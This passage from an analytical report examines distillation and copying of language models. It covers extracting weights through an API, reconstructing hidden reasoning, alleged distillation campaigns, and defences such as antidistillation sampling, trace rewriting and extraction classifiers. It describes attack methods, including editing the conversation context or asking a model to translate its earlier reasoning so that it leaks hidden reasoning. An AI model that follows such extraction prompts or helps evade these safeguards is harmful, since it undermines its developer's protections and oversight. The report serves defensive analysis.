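|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 5.00, 0.92 | 3.98, 0.97 | 0.57, 0.85 |
| LoRA only | 2.50, 0.65 | 2.46, 0.79 | 0.14, 0.66 |
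| LoRA with differential privacy | 1.67, 0.49 | 0.04, 0.50 | 0.07, 0.51 |

The attack did no better than guessing against the private students, so the measured protection was far better than the guarantee. But the medical student had improved by only 0.04 points, so the attack may have failed there because the student had learned almost nothing that could leak.

Khadem, Mousavi and colleagues (2026), in *DP-OPD*, achieved a stricter guarantee, with an ε of 2, when they distilled GPT-2 Large into a model about a tenth of its size. The student's perplexity (lower is better) was 41.7 on restaurant and shop reviews and 30.6 on patents, compared with 44.2 and 32.4 for an earlier private method. The guarantee covers only the records used to train the student. Khadem and colleagues assume that the teacher never saw the private data, so anything the teacher had memorised from its own training would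 be unprotected.

To protect the teacher's data, the developer has to train the teacher itself with differential privacy. Any student distilled from it on unrelated data then has the same guarantee, because further processing of a private result cannot weaken its privacy (*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, 2026). The drawback is that this adds noise to the training of the larger model, which lowers its quality. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that this loss becomes pronounced as models and datasets grow.

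The differential privacy guarantee also applies to single records, so someone with four records in the data has an effective ε of 8 if each record has an ε of 2. A model can still learn knowledge that appears in thousands of documents, so differential privacy is no substitute for unlearning. Resistance to relearning doesn't show that individuals are protected either, because Lee and colleagues removed broad skills and did not test whether an attacker could still identify training records.

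## How much of a model can be copied through its public interface?

A rival who can only send prompts to a model can copy some of its abilities, but hardly any of its weights. Hiding a model's reasoning traces makes copying harder but doesn't prevent it. American companies and agencies have made fairly detailed claims that Chinese developers queried American models on a large scale. They have published much less about how much the resulting models improved.

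### Recovering the weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without going through its owner. Imitating a model produces a new one, with different weights, that behaves like the original on some tasks. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues count both recovering the weights and imitating the model as model extraction, but they consider it impractical to recover all the weights of a model with billions of parameters.

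Recovering a small part is possible. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of Ada and Babbage, two of OpenAI's older models, for under $20 in queries. This layer takes the model's internal representation of the text so far, a list of h numbers, and turns it into one logit for every token in the vocabulary. With W for the layer's weights and g for the internal list, the logits are

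$$z = W g$$

A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while h, the model's width, is only a few thousand, so the model cannot produce most lists of logits. Every list it does produce is a linear combination of the h columns of the output matrix W. If an interface exposes enough information about probabilities, an attacker can reconstruct more than h of these lists and find h by counting how many are linearly independent. The attacker can also recover W from the lists, up to a linear transformation.

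Suppose a model has a width of 1, a vocabulary of three tokens, and the weights 2, 1 and −1 in its last layer. Its logits are always a multiple of (2, 1, −1), such as (4, 2, −2) or (6, 3, −3). An attacker who sees both of these outputs can tell that the width is 1 and that the weights are in the ratio 2 : 1 : −1, but not that the first weight is exactly 2.

Carlini and colleagues found widths of 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost under $2,000. The attack doesn't recover the earlier layers, which perform most of the model's computation. Zhao and colleagues cite the attack as showing that commercial systems with billions of parameters remain vulnerable, which makes the theft sound more complete than it was.

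### Imitating the abilities

A model can be imitated using only its answers. In *Thieves on Sesame Street!* (2019), Krishna, Tomar and colleagues copied several language systems built on BERT, including one that answers questions about a passage. Many of their queries were random sequences of words, yet for a few hundred dollars they got copies that performed only slightly worse than the originals. But each system did a single task, and the copies started from a public model of the same kind.

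In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of data from ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But fine-tuning closed little or none of the benchmark gap between the original models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, which the raters seem to have mistaken for ability.

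Gudibande and colleagues found that more imitation data of the same kind barely helped, while a stronger starting model helped considerably. Copying one narrow ability was also much easier than copying ChatGPT as a whole. Imitators trained on questions resembling those in a trivia benchmark closed much of the gap on that benchmark. A rival can therefore expect to gain more from its queries by targeting the specific abilities it wants than by collecting general conversation.

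### What reasoning traces add

DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, trained on R1's traces, came much closer to its teacher than the ChatGPT imitators did. But the traces can't account for all of the difference, because the student also started from a far better model than any Gudibande and colleagues had.

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, compared the effects of training on three forms of a teacher's responses, holding the starting model fixed. They chose R1 as the teacher because its reasoning traces are visible, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its responses to 10,000 problems. R1 provides no summaries, so another model wrote them. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and on JEEBench, which covers physics, chemistry and mathematics.

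| Student trained on | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 71.2% | 28.3% | 42.1% | 16.6% |
| R1's answers | 61.0% | 21.6% | 44.0% | 17.2% |
| R1's answers with summaries | 63.0% | 24.0% | 45.8% | 18.2% |
| R1's answers with full traces | 72.2% | 43.7% | 59.6% | 23.8% |

Training on answers alone made Qwen worse and helped Llama only slightly, and adding summaries changed little. The effect of full traces depended on the student and the task. They raised Qwen's JEEBench score by 15.4 points, closing about a quarter of its gap to R1, but hardly changed its MATH500 score. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had already optimised the model for that benchmark. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, full traces raised Qwen's score from 28.9% to 33.2% but lowered Llama's from 13.1% to 9.8%.

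Anthropic made a similar comparison with a much stronger teacher, Claude Opus 4.8. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an October 2026 article by 许 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports the results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. A student trained on full traces scored 80.4%, and one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%, a difference of 43 problems. A personal wiki, jc-aiwiki, lists Opus 4.8's own score as 88.6%. If the test conditions were the same, the student trained on full traces came within about 8 points of its teacher.

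The article doesn't report the student's score before training, so it's hard to know how much protection the summaries provided. If the student started at 40%, it gained 40.4 points from full traces and 31.8 from summaries, so switching to summaries reduced the gain by only about a fifth. If it started at 70%, it gained 10.4 points from full traces and 1.8 from summaries, a reduction of more than four-fifths. The student may also have started above 71.8%, in which case training on summaries made it worse, as training on R1's summaries did to Qwen.

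OpenAI compared exact traces with summaries on coding and defensive security tasks, and published its findings in November 2026 in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that the students given exact traces did better after fine-tuning and a light round of RL. It matters that the advantage remained after RL, because a rival would probably also run RL after distillation. But O'Shei gives neither the students' scores nor their starting point, so the size of the advantage is unknown. Both companies also have a commercial interest in keeping their traces private.

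### Reconstructing hidden traces

A commercial reasoning model usually shows its users an answer and perhaps a short summary of its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a rival could turn these into useful training data. They used the public traces of a different reasoning model to train an inversion model, which writes a plausible full trace from a question, a summary and an answer. They then gave the inversion model the target model's summaries and answers, and trained a student model on the traces it wrote.

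They first treated R1 as if its traces were hidden, so they could compare the reconstructions with the real ones. The helper was a weak R1 student with 1.5 billion parameters. The reconstructed traces averaged 4,972 tokens, compared with 6,131 for the real ones, and shared a fair amount of vocabulary with them (an overlap score of 53 out of 100). Training on the reconstructed traces raised Qwen's JEEBench score from 28.3% to 36.3%, about half the gain from real traces. When the inversion model had only R1's answers, Qwen reached just 29.7%, so in this test most of what the student learned came from the summaries.

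The commercial target in the May 2026 version of the paper is OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. Zhang and colleagues tried both the weak helper and a strong one, R1 itself.

| Student trained on | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 71.2% | 28.3% | 42.1% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% | 16.4% | 5.5% |
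| Traces reconstructed with the weak helper | 73.2% | 31.6% | 48.3% | 16.8% |
| The weak helper's own traces | 63.2% | 19.7% | 48.8% | 11.3% |
| Traces reconstructed with R1 | 76.0% | 43.7% | 52.4% | 19.9% |
| R1's own traces | 72.2% | 43.7% | 59.6% | 23.8% |

With R1 as the helper, reconstruction raised Qwen's JEEBench score from 28.3% before training to 43.7%, a gain of 15.4 points. Training on answers and summaries lowered it to 1.6%, so well over half of the 42-point difference between the two methods is damage from the summaries that reconstruction avoided. On MATH500, Llama scored 52.4% with reconstruction, also using R1, and 16.4% with answers and summaries.

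GPT-5.4 mini may have contributed little even to that gain. Training Qwen directly on R1's own traces also gave 43.7% on JEEBench, and Llama did better on both tests with R1's traces than with the reconstructed ones. A rival with access to R1 could therefore have done about as well without GPT-5.4 mini.

With the weak helper, Qwen scored 31.6% on JEEBench after training on reconstructed traces, compared with 19.7% after training on the helper's own, so GPT-5.4 mini clearly contributed something. Zhang and colleagues expect reconstruction to help most in this kind of case, where the target is much stronger than any model whose traces the rival can get. This case also most resembles copying a frontier model. Yet Qwen ended only 3.3 points above its starting score, closing about 6% of the gap to GPT-5.4 mini's 85.1%. The experiment shows that hiding traces doesn't fully protect a model, but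 it doesn't show that reconstructed traces can replace the real ones.

A larger budget would probably help the rival. Collecting 10,000 responses from GPT-5.4 mini cost $173. With R1 as the helper, raising the number of queries from 5,000 to 15,000 improved Qwen's score from 67.0% to 80.8% on MATH500 and from 38.8% to 44.5% on JEEBench. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, training with 10,000 queries left Qwen's score unchanged and lowered Llama's by 3 points. Small differences in these results mean little, since the paper gives Qwen's MATH500 score at 10,000 queries as 76.0% in one place and 77.6% in another.

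Outsiders have also extracted protected traces from commercial models, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026.

### The alleged campaigns

Accusations of large-scale copying go back at least to the release of R1 in January 2025. Lambert recalls in Interconnects that OpenAI accused DeepSeek at that time of stealing its reasoning traces. He thinks fear of distillation also led Google to stop showing Gemini's traces soon afterward. In February 2026, OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo saying that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on models from OpenAI and other American developers. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen suspicious activity from accounts associated with DeepSeek employees.

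Anthropic published its own accusations eleven days after the memo. It counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed them to three companies.

| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | Specific grounds for attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to particular researchers |
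| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure and timing that fitted its product plans |

MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths of the total, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1%. Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three attributions and that, in some cases, other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms. These grounds are sensible, but the post only describes the metadata, so outsiders can't check the match.

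Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The switch fits a deliberate effort to copy the best model available, but ordinary customers also switch quickly when a better model comes out. The metadata is therefore stronger evidence than the timing.

The accounts also make the exchanges hard to count. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used services that resell it. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic doesn't explain how it told them apart when it counted exchanges.

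Some of the exchanges had uses other than imitation. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria, which produces the scores that RL uses to reward good attempts. Anthropic adds that rivals also use Claude to write tens of thousands of tasks for RL. This slightly weakens Lambert's argument that a rival can copy answers but can't skip RL, because Claude can supply the tasks and the grades, though the rival still has to generate its own attempts. A count of tokens may therefore understate how useful an exchange was.

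In September 2026, OpenAI described a campaign that began in early July and targeted protected reasoning. OpenAI judged the campaign "consistent with adversarial distillation". That judgment concerns the purpose of the queries and doesn't establish that anyone trained a model on the results.

In their joint advisory, also from September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies say the Chinese government was likely aware. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) separately accuses Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, of distilling the cyber capabilities of leading American models.

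Some of the advisory's details don't fit the charge of distillation well. It lists GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot used, but OpenAI lets anyone download that model's weights under a permissive licence. It also reports that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for internal software development. Writing software with a coding tool is not distillation, though it may have broken Anthropic's terms.

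### Dates in the advisory

According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Most of the twelve were released too late to have been used for the original R1 and V3. The oldest Claude model on the list, Claude 3.7, came out in February 2025, about a month after R1. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps "GPT-4 Mini", if that means GPT-4o mini, were available in time.

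Later versions could have used the other teachers, but three of those came out after the period the advisory gives. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 (OpenAI, *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, 2025), Claude Opus 4.1 in the same month, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. The agencies may have combined several rounds of querying and several model versions into one sentence.

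The list is especially weak support for the idea that the original R1 learned to reason from American models. None of the listed teachers available in time to train R1 was a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1, the most obvious candidate and presumably the source of the traces that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of stealing, is not on the list. The published dates don't show that R1 learned this way, but they don't rule it out either, because the agencies may know more than they published.

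### Replies from China and the companies

Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States acts on the accusations by trying to constrain Chinese AI models. This threat does not settle whether the companies did what the Americans allege.

None of the accused companies seems to have responded publicly to the specific numbers of exchanges and accounts alleged. The closest thing to a response is an earlier statement by DeepSeek's researchers, who denied deliberately adding text from OpenAI's models in the last phase of V3's pretraining. That denial doesn't cover fine-tuning, which comes later and is where distilled answers would be most useful.

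### What did the resulting models gain?

A provider can use its logs to show that somebody sent millions of similar prompts, and can use metadata to link the sender to a company. Showing that the company gained an ability also requires evidence that it trained a model on the answers and that the model improved as a result. The evidence published so far is much stronger for the querying than for the improvement.

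Anthropic comes closest to showing how much copying contributed to a model with MiniMax, whose campaign it says it could follow from data collection to the new model's launch. But it reported no test of how that model would have performed without Claude's answers. It still asserts that the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

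The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the accused companies' development strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the data was cheap enough to be worth collecting even for a modest gain.

CNAS argues that the consequences are already visible, citing a Chinese military unit for psychological warfare against Taiwan that has worked on a system powered by DeepSeek. This is evidence of who uses DeepSeek's models, but it would be just as true if DeepSeek had never queried an American model.

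The number of exchanges is also an unreliable measure of how much a developer gains from copying a model. Martindale points out that a developer can buy conversations other people have had with the model, which would leave the provider no suspicious accounts to find. The Frontier Model Forum notes that what a student model learns depends partly on the computing power available to train it, so a company may collect more answers than it can use well.

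The experiments on traces give some idea of what is possible, but they can't fill this gap. Zhang and colleagues used small student models, which could have got most of their improvement from R1's public traces. Anthropic's student model did far better, and its score before training would probably be the most useful figure to publish next. That score would show how much a capable model gains from Claude's traces under controlled conditions, but the effect on MiniMax's or Moonshot's models would still be unknown.

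## Can a model be made hard to copy by distillation?

An owner can make distillation less effective, but nobody has shown how to prevent it while still selling access to a useful model. One approach alters the model's text so that students learn less from it. In published tests, this works well against a student that trains on everything it receives, but much less well against one that favours the most useful examples. Another approach, described by Anthropic and OpenAI, is to stop people from extracting their models' hidden reasoning. Both companies report large reductions in extraction, but neither seems to have tested how much a student could still learn from what leaks.

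### Antidistillation sampling

A reasoning model can usually word a correct solution in many ways, and some are worse for a student to learn from than others. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) uses this freedom to shift the teacher's choices towards tokens that would harm a student trained on them. The teacher's owner can't know which model a rival will train, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy student, as a stand-in.

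Let ℓ(θ) be the loss of a proxy student with weights θ on a held-out set of the teacher's reasoning traces. The harm from a candidate token x is the amount by which this loss would rise if the proxy took one small training step, of size η, on that token:

$$\Delta(x) = \ell\bigl(\theta + \eta\,\nabla \log p(x;\theta)\bigr) - \ell(\theta)$$

The teacher then draws its next token with probability

$$\pi(x) \propto \exp\left(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log p_T(x) + \lambda\,\Delta(x)\right)$$

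where p_T is the teacher's ordinary probability, τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence.

Computing Δ directly would take far too long, because the owner would have to try a training step for every token in the vocabulary before the teacher could write a single word. For small steps, however, Δ is proportional to the inner product of two gradients, that of the loss (call it g) and that of the token's log-probability. An inner product is the same in either order. So instead of moving the weights towards each token and checking the loss, the owner can move the weights along g and check how every token's probability changes:

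$$\hat\Delta(x) = \frac{\log p(x;\theta+\varepsilon g) - \log p(x;\theta-\varepsilon g)}{2\varepsilon}$$

The whole method then takes three steps:

1. Compute g once from the held-out traces.
2. Save two copies of the proxy, one made slightly worse at the task and one made slightly better.
3. For each token the teacher writes, run both copies and favour tokens that are more probable under the worse copy.

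Suppose the teacher, at temperature 1, assigns a probability of 55% to "so" and 45% to "then" as the next token, and the adjustment λΔ̂ is −0.5 for "so" and +0.5 for "then". The probability of "then" rises to 69%. If the teacher had assigned 99% to "so", the same adjustment would have raised "then" only from 1% to 2.7%. The method therefore mostly changes tokens where more than one option has a substantial probability, which helps to preserve the teacher's accuracy. The formula doesn't limit the loss of accuracy, so the owner has to try several values of λ and pick one for which the loss is acceptable.

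Savani and colleagues tested this using a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 as the teacher. The proxy was a Qwen model and the student a Llama model, both with 3 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the student's accuracy fell from 65% to 56% when the teacher's fell from 90% to 89%. Raising the teacher's temperature until its accuracy fell by the same amount did not lower the student's accuracy. On the general knowledge test MMLU, when the teacher's accuracy fell by 4 points, the student's fell from 52% to as low as 40%.

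Removing all of the benefit of distillation requires a much larger drop in the teacher's accuracy. The student did worse on GSM8K than it had without distillation only when the teacher's own accuracy fell to about 70%. At 70%, the teacher makes three times as many mistakes as it does at 90%, and few customers would accept that.

The traces also become harder to read. In one published example, from a setting where the teacher still got 82% of problems right, a solution about a girl saving for a wallet ends by calling her "Stingy Betty". In another, from a setting where the teacher got 71% right, the trace repeats the word "fiber", then includes a message to the user that the model isn't designed to help with sales calculations, and then reaches the correct answer.

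### Students that choose their examples

In these tests, the rival trains on every trace equally, but a real rival could give more weight to the traces that help. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) models distillation as a contest between teacher and student. The teacher alters its outputs to make them less useful to the student, within a limit on how far they may drift from its normal ones. The student then concentrates on the most useful outputs, within a limit on how selective it can be.

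Let v be the value of a trace to the student, which Allouah and colleagues estimate by asking whether a small training step on the trace would lower the student's loss on a validation set. They prove that the student's best response is to give each trace a weight proportional to

$$e^{\eta v}$$

Here η is how selective the student is, rather than the step size as before. It was 0.5 in the experiments, so if two traces had values of 2 and −2, the first would get 88% of the weight. The student re-estimates these values at each training step. One low-value trace breaks off after a sentence and repeats the word "raiding".

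The teacher's best response is the reverse, multiplying the probability of each output by e^(−λv). Antidistillation sampling approximates this rule, with v estimated from the proxy's gradients. Allouah and colleagues also derived a cheaper defence, Product-of-Experts (PoE), by assuming that an output is valuable when the teacher gives it a much higher probability than the proxy does. The rule then becomes a blend of the two models:

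$$\pi(x) \propto p_T(x)^{1-\gamma}\; p_P(x)^{\gamma}$$

where p_P is the proxy's probability and γ sets its share. PoE runs the proxy only once per token and needs no gradients.

They compared both defences using the same three models as Savani and colleagues. MATH is a set of competition problems.

| Test and defence | Teacher's accuracy | Student, all traces equal | Student, useful traces favoured | Generation time |
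|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87.2% | 57% | 56.7% | 1× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82.1% | 34% | 51.5% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, PoE | 81.6% | 39% | 49.5% | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 61.8% | 15.2% | 15.3% | 1× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61.2% | 9.0% | 13.5% | 3.9× |
| MATH, PoE | 60.1% | 9.0% | 12.9% | 2.3× |

The selective student scored about 50% higher than the passive one on both tests when the teacher used antidistillation sampling, a gain of about 17 percentage points on GSM8K and 4.5 on MATH. On GSM8K, the defence lowered the passive student's score by 23 points but the selective student's by only 5, so more than three-quarters of the protection disappeared. Favouring useful traces made no difference when the teacher had no defence, which suggests that the gain came from undoing the damage done by the defence.

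The owner gave up about 5 points of the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K to get those 5 points of protection. On MATH the defences reduced the teacher's accuracy by less, but the selective student lost only about 2 points. This loss is less than twice the statistical uncertainty from three training runs, so it is unclear how much protection remained.

Allouah and colleagues call their results a lower bound on what a rival could recover, because their student used only traces it already had. A real rival could also choose its prompts, send more queries or repair the text. Filtering out bad traces also helped, but less than weighting the traces. The gap between passive and selective students also appeared with another family of defences.

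The selective student needs a validation set with trustworthy solutions. These are easy to find for school mathematics, but a rival who wants a new ability from a frontier model may have few examples to check against. The weighting might work less well in that case, which the experiments don't cover.

Savani and colleagues' method also slows generation. They estimated that it would roughly double the computation, but in later tests it took 2.9 to 3.9 times as long as ordinary generation. PoE was faster, and an AI judge rated its traces easier to check. The judge's scores agreed fairly well with one person's ratings of 30 traces. Since PoE also protected the teacher about as well against a selective student, it seems the better choice.

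All these students were small and scored about 1% on both tests before training. Much of their improvement probably came from learning to write out a solution and give the answer in the expected format. A rival would start from a model that already reasons well, and these results are only weak evidence of how much altered traces would harm such a model.

### Rewriting the traces

Another defence lets the teacher write normally, then has a second model rewrite each trace. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 7-billion-parameter teacher, with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the rewriter. The rewriter must keep the final answer correct and the text coherent while making the reasoning less useful for training another model.

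The simplest version describes this goal in a prompt. A stronger version searches for a better prompt. One model proposes instructions for rewriting the traces, and the researchers score each set by how much accuracy proxy students lose when trained on the rewritten traces. The model then uses the scores to propose new instructions. Ma and colleagues also tried altering the traces with gradients, which took more computation and worked less well.

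With the best prompt, students scored below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH, and their accuracy was as much as 61% lower than that of students trained on the unaltered traces. More capable students lost more accuracy, perhaps because they learned the bad reasoning more thoroughly. If this trend holds for larger models, it would partly answer the worry about small students.

The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH. Ma and colleagues explain that the rewriter corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. It could do this because it is a much larger model than the teacher. An owner protecting its best model will usually have no better model to use as the rewriter, so it is unlikely to get this benefit, and it would also have to generate every trace twice.

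Ma and colleagues tested two adaptive attackers. One paraphrased the traces before training, and the other gave more weight to the informative steps within each trace. Both produced worse students than plain training did. This is encouraging, but the paraphraser was a 2021 tool that tends to destroy the structure of mathematical reasoning, and neither attacker weighted whole traces by their value, as Allouah's student did.

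The two attackers also did not try to repair the reasoning. The rewritten traces still end in correct answers, so a rival could ask another model to write new reasoning that leads to each answer. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov tested a similar reconstruction, and answers without summaries helped only slightly, so the rival might gain little beyond what the other model already knew.

A rival could also use the correct answers for reinforcement learning, which needs no traces. Ma and colleagues tested only fine-tuning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* raises this objection in its title.

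Rewriting a trace may also make it less useful to people who read it to check an answer. Ma and colleagues require the rewritten text to keep its meaning, but Allouah and colleagues found that rewriting can considerably reduce a trace's quality. Making traces hard to distill conflicts somewhat with keeping them readable, because reasoning that a person can follow and verify is probably also good training material.

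### A watermark in the reasoning

The same rewriter can mark the traces so that the owner can detect a student trained on them. It works a short statement of the form "trigger = target" into 10% of traces. A student that learns this association has, in effect, a harmless backdoor, which the owner can later check for by querying a suspect model.

Ma and colleagues repeated the check 100 times on each of three students. With five queries, they detected the mark in 100% of trials for an 8-billion-parameter Llama student and 98% for a small Qwen student, but only 55% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama student. With 20 queries, they detected it in at least 99% of trials for all three. The check wrongly detected the mark in at most 2% of trials on models that had not trained on the marked traces.

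The mark survived three attempts to remove it: paraphrasing, a method designed to remove statistical watermarks, and a filter that deleted the tokens around every equals sign. All three also lowered the student's accuracy, and the filter lowered it most because it destroys most of the mathematics. The tests apply to a rival who doesn't know the mark's content. A more careful rival might look for an odd equation that recurs in unrelated problems and delete only that. The main drawback for ordinary users is an irrelevant statement in one trace out of ten.

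### Protecting hidden reasoning

Commercial developers already hide their models' full reasoning traces, so they put much of their effort into stopping people from getting the models to repeat those traces. According to OpenAI, the attackers in the campaign it described in September 2026 "manipulated model interactions" until the model reproduced its protected reasoning, without breaking the company's encryption or getting into a database.

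Attackers can try to extract a model's hidden reasoning through its programming interface (API). A program using the API sends the earlier conversation back with each new request, and the model can draw on its earlier hidden reasoning. An attacker can edit that conversation and then ask the model to spell out its previous thoughts. 许 reports that attackers have also asked Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language or write it inside particular tags.

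Anthropic's defence has three layers, by the same account:

- Restricted access. With Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, API accounts created after August 31, 2026 can't edit Claude's context history. Older models can't read newer models' reasoning, and only the organisation that made a request can use the reasoning Sonnet 5.5 produced for it.
- A two-stage classifier that detects and blocks attempts at extraction. Its false positive rate is below 0.1%.
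- Penalties for repeated attempts. Persistent accounts get tighter usage limits, and since September 24 Anthropic has charged for blocked requests when the safeguard that blocked them has a false positive rate below 0.1%.

OpenAI's defence is similar. O’Shei explains that OpenAI's API ties hidden reasoning to the messages before it, and drops the reasoning if anyone edits one of those messages. Classifiers also scan the instructions that a model sends to outside tools, since an attacker could have the model put its reasoning there. OpenAI has trained its models to resist extraction too, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a short news item written by an AI model.

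Anthropic and OpenAI also ban accounts. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands, some within two hours of the start of an attack. DoNews reports that OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands a week.

### What the companies counted

Anthropic estimates that its new methods have reduced the data harvested by distillers by "around 90 to 99 percent", but calls the evidence early. It measured the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extracted, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). OpenAI measured the share of extraction attempts that succeeded in its own tests, comparing GPT-6 Astra with the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

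| | Result | What was counted | Who attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90–99% lower | Reasoning tokens extracted | Suspected distillers |
| OpenAI, earlier requests | 54.0% to 0.2% | Successful attempts | Six AI models |
| OpenAI, current request | 22.9% to 0.9% | Successful attempts | Six AI models |

The first OpenAI result is an average over several in-house tests, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). The second pair of figures and the number of attacking models come from DoNews.

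Anthropic's figure has the advantage of covering people who actually wanted the data, but it includes only the extraction Anthropic notices. *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction* (Abdullahi, 2026) accordingly describes the extraction as "suspected". If some distillers switched to a method that the classifier misses, the count would fall while they kept collecting data.

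The remaining 1–10% could also be enough to train on. Lambert's estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax is 150 to 400 billion tokens, although not all of that was hidden reasoning. If a rival had been extracting that much reasoning, a 90% cut would leave 15 to 40 billion tokens, and a 99% cut would leave 1.5 to 4 billion. DeepSeek trained R1's students on about 4.3 billion.

OpenAI's figures are easier to interpret because the company knows how many attempts its attackers made. Extracting reasoning from the current request is now the easier route, with a success rate of 0.9%. If real attempts succeeded at the same rate, a rival who wanted 10,000 traces would need about 1.1 million attempts, compared with 44,000 before. That is a large increase, but the campaigns against Claude involved 16 million exchanges. A million extraction attempts would also be much easier to notice than a million ordinary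 questions, so account bans add to the protection.

The published accounts don't make clear whether OpenAI's attacking models had information about how the new defences work and time to adapt to them. The 0.2% attack success rate would be more convincing if they did, because defensive distillation had a similarly low rate until someone adapted the attack to it.

However, part of the defence should hold up better than defensive distillation did. If the API drops the old reasoning whenever someone edits the conversation, the model can't repeat it, no matter how the attacker asks. The model needs its current reasoning while it writes an answer, so protecting that reasoning has to rely on training and classifiers. This may be why attack success fell by a factor of 270 for reasoning from earlier requests but only 25 for reasoning from the current one.

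Neither company seems to have trained a student on the reasoning that attackers can still extract. Both trained students on full and summarised traces, but those experiments measured how much the hidden reasoning would help a rival, not how well the defences protect it. Testing the defences would mean training one student on the data that attackers could collect before the changes and another on the data they could collect afterwards with the same budget. Even a defence that prevented all extraction of the hidden reasoning would leave a rival the answers and summaries that every customer receives.

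### Costs for honest customers

Even with a false positive rate below 0.1%, a company that sends a million legitimate requests could have up to 1,000 of them blocked, if the rate applies to each request. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out that Anthropic may charge for these even though the customer gets no response. Developers who ask Claude to explain or translate its earlier work for good reasons are probably blocked more often than people who ask for recipes, because their requests look more like an attacker's.

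Some developers also have to update their software because of the limits on editing a conversation. Anthropic loses revenue too, since distillers are paying customers. It reports that it has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and given up what it calls meaningful revenue. The company argues that the industry's incentives favour doing nothing, and that its efforts may achieve little if distillers can move to a less protected model. This argument is fair and applies to OpenAI as well.

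O'Shei objects that users pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them. When an AI agent works through a long task, its reasoning often shows the first sign that something is going wrong, and a user who can't see it may notice only after the agent has done damage. This is a good argument against hiding traces in general, but a weaker one against the latest changes, because both companies were already hiding full traces from ordinary users. The developer can still monitor the hidden reasoning, but users have to rely on the developer to notice and report problems.

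The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. Altering only those answers would spare most customers the lower accuracy and garbled text found in the experiments. But a customer wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers without knowing it, whereas they would notice a blocked request.

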